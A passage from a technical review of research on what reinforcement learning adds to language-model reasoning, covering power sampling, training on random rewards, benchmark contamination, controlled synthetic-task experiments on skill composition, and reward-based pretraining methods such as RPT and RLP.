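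The table compares their main result with later tests in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which used the same α and number of rewriting steps. All figures are single-attempt scores in percent.

| Experiment | Low-temperature sampling | Most likely token each time | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 69.0 | not reported | 74.8 | 78.5 |
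| 2026: Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| 2026: Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| 2026: Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| 2026: Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 2026: Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Karan and Du emphasise that power sampling scored 25 points above the base model's 49.6%, but lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of those points. Their largest reported advantage over reinforcement learning, about 60 points on a programming benchmark, is also weak evidence for power sampling. GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while low-temperature sampling reached 58.5%. Still, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 and kept the base model's variety over many attempts.

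On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition nearly doubled. This method risks repetition because language models tend to give high probability to text that repeats what came before.

The AIME result doesn't rule out sharpening in principle. The later test allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072 but kept 16 blocks, so each block grew from 192 to 512 tokens. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more rewriting steps, so the sampler may have ended up far from its target. A faster method, *Power-SMC* (2026), matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons, but none used AIME. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original sampler's slow progress to picking positions uniformly, although the power distribution differs from the base model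 mainly at a few uncertain decision points. So far, sharpening reproduces part of the gain on easier problems and little or none of it on AIME.

### Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several reward rules and measured the change on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding responses by coin flip raised it by 21.4. The wrong-label and coin-flip rewards nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. OLMo2 models, for example, gained substantially only when correct answers were rewarded.

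Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. In 65% of its responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output without being able to run it. It was right in 60.9% of those responses, compared with 35.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. To test whether code reasoning causes higher scores, they made models begin their responses with "Let's solve this using Python," without further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

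Code reasoning can't fully explain the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. With correct rewards, code use rose and then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. They take this as a sign that correct rewards also taught the model something.

A reward set by coin flip carries no information about the answer, so it should push each token's probability up as often as down. Clipping can break this balance. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with probability 0.85. The usual clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the token's earlier probability, which here are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so clipping restrains only the downward pushes. On average, training then favours tokens that were already very likely.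 A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains it in both directions. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, runs without clipping did not reliably improve, though some rose or fell by chance.

### Were the test problems already in the training data?

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly helped Qwen recall memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

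They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance beyond the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

The completion test is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards, because it also changed the type of problem and rewarded near misses instead of using a right-or-wrong check. A model may also have fewer useful habits for training to bring out on long calculations. Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations, since a memorised answer is high-probability text, which clipping would reinforce.

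Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful signal, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

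The starting score is also unreliable. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could greatly raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before any training. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning to learning the prompt format, because the untrained model did far better without the chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples. A revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect improved capability. Shao and colleagues recommend testing methods on several model families.

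Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3, so some of the borrowed tokens in the token-replacement experiments could be helping the base model recall a solution. But token replacement also recovered 86.5% of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, so the sparse pattern is unlikely to depend on Qwen's training data.

### Changes in the weights, and what the model forgets

The change also appears sparse inside the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning doesn't update all of a model's weights, even when all of them can be updated. This finding is separate from the one about 4% of tokens, because a single weight can affect the model's output on every prompt.

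Rounding can exaggerate this kind of sparsity. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At the Qwen3 experiment's learning rate of one in a million, a weight of that size might need about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. A count of unchanged weights can therefore include many that training had begun to move. A small share of weights also doesn't imply a small capacity for learning. One per cent of a four-billion-weight model is 40 million weights, far more than enough to hold the 5.3 million bits that R1-Zero's correctness checks could have supplied.

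A change that leaves most of a model's behaviour alone should also preserve more of its earlier abilities. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own current outputs, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that it can make a model correct while keeping it closer to the base model, as measured by KL divergence. In the earlier example with a wrong answer A and two correct answers, B and C, the filtered model has a divergence of 1.20 from the base model. A model that perfectly imitates a teacher's examples containing only C has a divergence of 2.30, although both models are always correct. A model that collapsed onto B would have a divergence of 1.61, which is still less than the imitating model's.

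On this account, the source of the training texts matters more than the use of a reward. Rejection fine-tuning is supervised, but ideally it produces the same filtered model. Supervised training on solutions from another source would cause more forgetting than supervised training on the model's own solutions. However, divergence on the training task is only an indirect guide to what happens on other tasks. GRPO can also cause forgetting, as it did in the experiments with invented algebraic systems.

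## Controlled experiments: models whose pretraining data are known

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed in 1,024 attempts, training may have taught it something new, or may have made a solution the base model rarely produced more likely. To tell which, we need to know what the base model had already seen, and we can't know this for most released models because their pretraining data are private and web-scale. Some researchers therefore pretrain a small model only on data generated by a program they wrote. They know every kind of problem the model has seen, and they can remove a skill from the data to test the effect. Others teach invented skills to a released model, which gives less control because the model still has whatever it learned from the web.

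### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem by building a graph in which some quantities depend on others, then turning it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. They measured a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations. The pretraining data included only problems with 2 to 10 operations.

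Because the program has access to the graph, it can check each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer matched. Lucky guesses, which complicate pass@k on AIME, therefore have almost no effect on the results here.

They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. On test problems inside the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, whichever range they used, because the base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. Beyond ten operations, the choice of range mattered. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's accuracy was close to zero.

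Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's edge of competence, meaning problems it usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts. These problems give GRPO the mix of successes and failures it needs. The edge moves as the model improves, so the researchers recommend remeasuring it periodically and choosing new training problems.

This could explain much of the disagreement over released models. Yue and colleagues tested on problems that base models mostly solve with enough attempts, and Zhang and colleagues would expect no gain in pass@k at large k on such problems.

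Their own gains are weaker evidence of a new ability than they suggest. Both models got 128 attempts, but a strict test for new abilities would give the base model many more. A success rate of 0.43% on every problem would produce a pass@128 of 42%. Unreliable arithmetic also doesn't seem to fully explain the base model's failure on long problems. If it solved ten-operation problems half the time and its errors were independent, it would solve twenty-operation problems a quarter of the time. It had never seen a solution longer than ten operations, so it may have learned to stop at about that length, and training on slightly longer problems may have removed that habit.

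### What the earlier stages have to supply

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on one kind of story with 2 to 20 operations, plus varying amounts of a second kind that appeared only in two-operation problems. They then ran reinforcement learning on both kinds at every length. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models didn't learn to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, they did, even at 20 operations, and gains in pass@128 reached 60 points. The two-operation examples were enough for the models to apply reasoning learned from the first kind of story to the second. Correct solutions to short problems mostly copied structures from the first kind, while those to longer problems contained more new structures.

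One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, all on one narrow kind of problem. Most specialised subjects make up far less than 1% of a web corpus. We can't tell from the experiment whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

Mid-training can supply what pretraining left out. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training, which was next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning on the same range. By their formula, one reinforcement learning problem with six rollouts uses as much computation as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Using most of the computation for mid-training worked best on new problems from that range, but on problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to use 80% for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning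 alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

The comparison is fair on computation but not on information, because mid-training gives the model worked solutions while reinforcement learning only scores the model's own attempts. Developers do face this choice, though, and Zhang and colleagues cite similar evidence from larger models. Wang et al. (2025) found that after mid-training on structured reasoning, Llama models performed about as well under reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models.

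A reward can also carry more information than a check of the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{answer}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{steps}}$$

where the first reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the second is the share of correct steps. With α = 0.2, a solution with nine of twelve steps right earns 0.8 if its answer is correct and 0.6 if it isn't. They also tried a stricter rule that pays only when the answer and all the steps are correct, which would have given the flawed Aimeville rollout nothing. Checking the steps raised pass@1 by four to five points on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced errors in the structure of solutions. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the test also required correct steps and the answer-only reward didn't. Outside such artificial tasks, a developer rarely has an exact check for every step.

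### Combining functions learned separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether a model can combine skills it has practised only one at a time. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "book" becomes "bok". Another appends the string's reverse, so "bok" becomes "bokkob". The researchers showed the model the definitions, collected its correct answers, fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, and from then on showed it only the names.

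They then ran reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward on single functions, on pairs, or on a mixture, and tested the models on functions left out of this second stage. Training only on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Training that included pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on a chain longer than two.

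The kinds of errors also changed. Before this training, more than half of the responses to three-function problems ignored the composition, often by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and the most common error was applying one of the functions incorrectly.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a number puzzle. Given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, the model has to find 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by supervised training solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on string functions raised this to 35% when the training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model that had trained on pairs of string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

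Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill, but the experiment doesn't rule out a weaker explanation. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in its pretraining data. The supervised stage then trained it only on single calls, which may have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs might have partly restored the suppressed ability. The success on Countdown is consistent with this explanation, since a model that stops too early would do badly there too.

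Either way, composition needed training of its own. This seems to conflict with Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment on invented algebraic systems, where training on single operations was enough to improve performance on chains. A likely explanation is that their models already attempted every operation in a chain, so more reliable steps gave more correct chains. Yuan and colleagues' model mostly didn't attempt the full chain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry as Yuan and colleagues: training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

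### Compound steps in a rewrite grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided uncertainty about pretraining by inventing a language with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one of up to three strings, and each string contracts back to exactly one letter. They pretrained a model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the next stage, the model had to contract a long word to a particular letter in at most 256 tokens.

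If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the word "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model writes out the whole word before and after each step, so solutions with many steps run out of space. The step-by-step solution just fits at the easiest of five levels, and each further level needs one more step.

Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest of five levels, and 19%, 6%, 0% and 0% at the successively harder ones. Each level had 16 test problems, so the model failed all 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels. At 95% confidence, its average success rate there was below about one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning on the three easier levels, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. This is much closer to a strict test of whether reinforcement learning extends a model's capabilities, though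 the two hardest levels had only 32 problems in total.

The trained model got there by taking compound steps, which were absent from the pretraining data. Some were sequential, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", and others contracted two separate parts of a word at once. Compound steps were rare at first, began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its sequential compound steps at earlier checkpoints, so it was building up a repertoire.

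The base model may already have done this to some extent. No step-by-step solution fits within the limit at the second and third levels, so its few successes there must have used shortcuts, valid or invalid. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so both kinds of shortcut could earn it.

### Why rejection fine-tuning levels off

In the string and grammar experiments, rejection fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning on the same problems. Yuan and colleagues' version reached only 15% on pairs of functions and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. On the grammar problems, rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first and then stopped improving.

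Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the model with rejection fine-tuning also tried many unfamiliar rewrites, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain this result. But most of those rewrites were invalid. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the whole text of a successful rollout, including any invalid rewrites that happened to do no harm.

GRPO can correct for this by using the failures. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and in five of the six failures. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the successes and makes the shortcut in one of them more likely. GRPO gives that success an advantage of +1.73 and gives each of the five failures −0.58. These add up to −1.15, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. In general, with n successes among G rollouts, the sign of the push is the sign of

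$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where k⁺ is the number of successes that contain the shortcut and k⁻ the number of failures that do.

With unlimited samples, the two methods would still start in the same direction, as noted earlier. In the example, the shortcut appears in half of the successes but in three quarters of all rollouts, so training on enough successes would also reduce it. The failures help because real training uses few samples, only four rollouts per problem in this experiment. Running GRPO without negative advantages would test whether that accounts for the plateau.

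Rejection fine-tuning's bias towards easy problems could also contribute to the plateau. In the grammar experiment, 60% of the training problems came from the easiest level and 20% from each of the next two. If a model succeeded on 90%, 20% and 5% of attempts at these levels, about 92% of the accepted texts would be solutions to the easiest problems, which need no compound steps.

### The same test with logic circuits

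Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a released model about a hundred times larger. The model had to simplify circuits of logic gates within 128 tokens. The gates had meaningless names, and supervised examples taught the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time. For example, A XOR (B XOR B) equals A because B XOR B is always false. Reaching A takes two steps with the method in the supervised examples, whereas a compound step gets there directly.

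The researchers used 40 test circuits at each of four levels where the one-gate-at-a-time solution was too long. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels, respectively, in 16 attempts. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was valid, and each solution they counted contained at least one compound step.

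The model had learned more than fixed strings. In all 42 circuits where the two patterns required by training were relevant, it applied them correctly, with new variable names each time. It also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in seven of nine cases, although neither the examples nor the training problems required this. But it missed all 11 chances to simplify (X AND Y) OR X to X. Unlike all the patterns it did apply, this one has no part that reduces to a constant.

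Qwen3-4B's pretraining data must have included Boolean algebra, so the model may have recognised familiar rules behind the new names. The circuit results therefore show that the effect isn't confined to tiny models, but the evidence that the steps were new comes from the grammar results.

In both experiments, though, the problems were hard because the response limit was short. With more tokens, the base model could probably have solved many of them one step at a time. Doing several steps' work in a single written step is a gain, but the experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning can find a method for a problem that the base model couldn't solve at any length.

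### When no full solution is ever sampled

Qu proposes two measurements of a base model to predict what reinforcement learning can do with it. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each component of the solution when told which operation to apply to which input. Qu measures primitive coverage by the score of the weakest component, because one weak component can prevent a correct solution.

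If both measurements are high, the model is in the amplification regime. Reinforcement learning makes its existing solutions more frequent, so it raises pass@1 much more than pass@k at large k. A model that can perform every component but almost never completes a solution is composition-limited. It can learn the combination from reward only if some rollouts succeed. If none do, it needs worked examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress. A model that lacks some of the components is acquisition-limited and probably needs supervised training or mid-training before reinforcement learning.

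Qu's test used the two operations on five-digit strings described earlier, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu prepared three small models in six ways, then ran the same reinforcement learning on each. Each cell gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, in that order.

| Supervised training | Chains solved in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning (%) | Single-attempt success afterwards (%) |
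|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Moving only, plus 100 worked chains | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Moving only, plus 300 worked chains | 3 / 2 / 9 | 17 / 23 / 40 |
| Moving and adding | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 48 / 0 |
| Moving and adding, plus 100 worked chains | 18 / 63 / 7 | 45 / 98 / 31 |
| Moving and adding, plus 300 worked chains | 89 / 99 / 53 | 99 / 99 / 87 |

Eight of the nine models that had solved no test problem beforehand still solved none afterwards. The exception was the Gemma model that had solved a few of its training problems. The other nine models, which had each solved at least one test problem beforehand, all improved. Full-solution support therefore predicted the outcome well.

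Primitive coverage was a poorer guide. The models that had learned only to move the digit improved after 300 worked chains. They could then add three within a chain, although they still scored close to zero when asked to do it as a separate task. Qu concedes that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage improves predictions based on full-solution support. However, the worked examples were more useful to models that knew both operations. After 100 chains, those models could solve between 7% and 63% of the test problems in 64 attempts, while the others still couldn't solve any.

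*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result with chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the supervised data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When the supervised data included no chains, reinforcement learning did not improve performance, even though the model knew the individual skills. The paper notes a tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, who gave their model no worked compositions.

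The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning. At that rate, more than half of their groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one correct composition to learn from, and two-function problems should be easier still.

Pretraining can also supply these beginnings without showing any complete solution. In the rewrite grammar, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. Models that saw few contractions never reliably developed compound steps. The researchers then kept the number of contractions the same as in a successful version of the data, but had fewer of them occur in a row. The model trained on these data also failed to develop compound steps reliably. It needed to have seen one contraction follow another, not just each component separately.

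### Skills that do not combine, and structures that stay hard

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *OMEGA*, using mathematics problems from 40 generators. They trained Qwen models and tested three kinds of generalisation. The models improved notably on the simplest kind, which involved harder versions of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one.

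They improved much less when they had to combine two skills. In one example, a model is trained to find greatest common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials, and is then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. They improved little or not at all on problems that required a different approach. One of these asks how many words of length n can be formed from three letters, using each at most n − 1 times. Working through cases, as in the training problems, becomes laborious, and it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times.

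Yuan and colleagues reply that OMEGA trained each skill in isolation, so nothing in the reward encouraged composition. In their own experiments, training on single functions also failed to produce composition, which supports the reply. But the reply doesn't explain the models' failure to change approach, and none of the experiments that reportedly produced new compositions tested for that failure.

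Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that the structure of a solution matters as well as its length. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The trained models solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and over 40% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. They also removed every puzzle of the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, and a model trained without them still learned to use these forms. The base model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget.

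Some forms of solution remained difficult. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, a solution is 8/(3 − 8/3). The model has to write "8/" before it has worked out the rest, so it must plan ahead. The smallest model was correct 61% of the time when its final expression divided one number by a combination of the other three, 77% when it divided a combination of three by one number, and 88% when it divided a pair by a pair. The largest model's rates were closer together, at 80%, 83% and 91%. Supervised training produced a different order of difficulty, so the order doesn't depend only on the puzzle.

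Reinforcement learning may therefore steer a model away from solutions that need planning. Park and colleagues looked for this effect in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which writes formal proofs, by examining proofs that split into two parts. The second part was longer in 35% of these proofs in the supervised training data, and in 29% on the same problems after reinforcement learning. The evidence is indirect because they had to use the supervised data as a stand-in for the model before reinforcement learning.

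The pretraining mixture can also determine which habits reinforcement learning strengthens. Rosie Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Echo Chamber* (2025) by controlling the mixture. According to Qu's summary, reinforcement learning concentrated the models' outputs on patterns established in pretraining, across several algorithms and model sizes, and it amplified different patterns when the mixture was different. This is expected in the amplification regime, and it does not rule out new compositions outside that regime.

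### How far small synthetic tasks carry over

These experiments are easier to interpret than experiments on natural problems, because a string function has one correct output and the researcher knows every component of a solution. A proof or a large program can usually be broken down in several ways, and nobody can list the necessary skills beforehand. A low score on one component may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong breakdown, which makes it hard to classify a model as composition-limited on a natural task.

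Model size and the breadth of pretraining data could affect these results in either direction. A web-trained model may have seen fragments of almost any skill, which would give reinforcement learning more to build on than in a model trained only on arithmetic stories. The experiments with tiny models could therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can do. But a web-trained model would also solve more problems before reinforcement learning, leaving fewer that could reveal a new ability. The exact values of thresholds such as 1% exposure or 300 worked chains are unlikely to carry over to web-trained models.

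The edge-of-competence account is easier to test on natural problems because the test requires no knowledge of the pretraining data. A researcher could sort competition problems by the base model's success rate, train separate copies of the model on the easy, rarely solved and never solved problems, and compare their pass@k at large k on new problems. Cai and colleagues tested a similar curriculum, but theirs used teacher-written solutions.

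Such a test could show that a model solves more problems, but not whether the skill was absent from its pretraining data. To check that, researchers would need a model with public training data, such as Olmo. Even then, they could find only the forms of the skill they thought to search for.

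## Experiments that use reward during pretraining

The experiments described so far use reward only after pretraining has finished, but some researchers have used it earlier. Two methods, RPT and RLP, score a model's reasoning by how well the model then predicts ordinary text, so they don't need problems with answer keys. Another approach keeps the usual reward for correct answers but applies it to models partway through pretraining.

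To compare the methods, suppose a training text reads, "The remaining 219 comes from residents who own all four things, and each adds three, so there are 73." After "there are", the next token is "73" (some models would split it in two). If the model gives "73" a probability of 0.05, the ordinary loss at this position is 3.0, and training raises that probability directly. Training does the same for every other token of the sentence in a single pass, but the model cannot write out the division before predicting "73".

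### RPT: a reward for guessing the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June 2025. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes a chain of thought, and puts its prediction of what comes next in a box. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the passage continues with "73", the model earns 1 for predicting "73" and 0 for "72" or "seventy-three". A version of the reward that checked only the first token worked about as well.

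The text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so a small model first picked out the positions where the next token was uncertain. The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, so this experiment added reward after post-training, despite its name.

RPT uses a lot of compute for the amount of text it covers. Training ran GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step and eight rollouts per position. Scoring those 256,000 positions took about two million rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each, or as many as 17 billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining computes a loss at that many positions by processing 63 passages of 4,096 tokens. If the rollouts averaged 1,000 tokens, RPT would generate 8,000 tokens for every token it scored, which is infeasible for a corpus of trillions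 of tokens.

On held-out OmniMATH text, the starting model's ordinary next-token predictions were right 41.6% of the time on the easiest of three sets of uncertain positions and 20.4% on the hardest. After RPT, the model reached 45.1% and 23.8%. These gains are modest for a model that can write thousands of tokens before each guess. They also combine the benefits of reasoning and of practice on OmniMATH, because the starting model had no further training on that text. When the starting model tried to reason before predicting, it was right only 1% to 3% of the time, so much of what the model learned from RPT must have been how to do this unfamiliar task at all.

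Dong and colleagues also fitted a power law to the rise in accuracy with computation, and it matched closely. But the curve has three adjustable parameters and they fitted it to six checkpoints, so the close match is weak evidence about much larger runs.

The results on ordinary questions matter more. The score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. The model also beat a 32-billion-parameter model by 14.6 and 1.8 points, but the larger model had to answer without reasoning. Dong and colleagues claim that these leads were about 22 and 7 points, figures that match the gaps with the 14-billion-parameter model in their own results.

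A further test trained each model with RLVR on 256 problems. The starting model went from 51.2% to 52.7% and the RPT model from 56.3% to 58.3%, so nearly all of the final difference (5.1 of 5.6 points) existed before RLVR. A model given ordinary next-token training on OmniMATH fell to 10.7%, and RLVR raised it only to 13.0%. This is a weak baseline because imitating short written solutions probably destroyed the long reasoning that the distilled model relied on, a habit that a base model would not have had.

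### RLP: a reward for useful thoughts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, proposed a reward that doesn't require an exact guess. The model reads the text so far, h, and writes a thought, c. The reward measures how much the thought raises the log-probability of the token x that actually follows:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x\mid h,c)-\log \bar p_\phi(x\mid h)$$

The first term is the current model's prediction after the thought. The second is the prediction a baseline makes without the thought. The baseline's weights φ are a slowly moving average of the current model's weights. RLP needs no verifier because the right token is already in the text and the score is computed from the model's probabilities. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces cross-entropy.

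For the Aimeville sentence, with invented probabilities, the two methods would pay as follows:

| Thought before the token | Probability of "73" | Boxed guess | RPT reward | RLP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 219 divided by 3 is 73 | 0.90 | 73 | 1 | 2.89 |
| A whole number comes next | 0.10 | 70 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 219 divided by 3 is 72 | 0.01 | 72 | 0 | −1.61 |

RLP therefore gives some reward to a vague but helpful thought. It can also rank thoughts at positions where no rollout predicts the token correctly, where RPT would have no signal.

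The moving baseline has no effect on training in the algorithm that Hatamizadeh and colleagues publish, although they argue that it keeps the comparison fair and discourages reward hacking. Each thought's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, up to a constant factor. Every thought in a group has the same baseline, so the baseline cancels. If the baseline had given "73" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.05, all three rewards would fall by 2.30 and all three advantages would stay the same. The second thought would then be worse than not thinking, but training would still slightly favour it. Consistent with this, scores ranged only from 38.8% to 39.5% across four settings for the speed of the moving average.

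RLP has no ordinary next-token loss either. Its update directly adjusts only the probabilities of the thought's tokens, so next-token prediction improves only because it uses the same weights.

### Is RLP better than more pretraining?

The main comparison starts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a true base model. RLP trained the model for 200 steps on Nemotron-CrossThink, a dataset of questions and reasoning, sampling 16 thoughts at one random position in each document. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks.

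| Further training | Text read (tokens) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same amount of text | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, similar computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

The best evidence for RLP is its 5.3-point lead over ordinary next-token training with a similar amount of computation, though the match is rough. Hatamizadeh and colleagues counted each generated token as one training token and argue that this favours the baseline, since generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, so each thought token takes more computation than an ordinary training token. The baseline also used a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁶, which is normal for reinforcement learning but very low for next-token training, and this may have weakened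 its results.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to give a usable answer. When the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens during training, the average fell to 11.5%, compared with 34% for the untrained model, presumably because the model had learned to stop early. RLP also raised an early checkpoint of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 30% to 81% on the school word problems of GSM8K. But that checkpoint had scored only 12% on MMLU, where random guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form.

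If RLP mainly taught such habits, ordinary post-training should remove most of its advantage. It did for a nearly finished Nemotron checkpoint, where identical post-training cut RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining from 18.5 points (61.3% against 42.8%) to 2.8 (68.1% against 65.3%). For the small Qwen model, trained on a billion tokens of general text, the lead fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. The gains therefore shrink when measured in points, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that they "compound" with post-training. The Qwen comparison matched the amount of text but not the computation, so we don't know whether RLP would keep its lead over a model given the same computation through more pretraining or a longer post-training run.

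### Tests on other text and larger models

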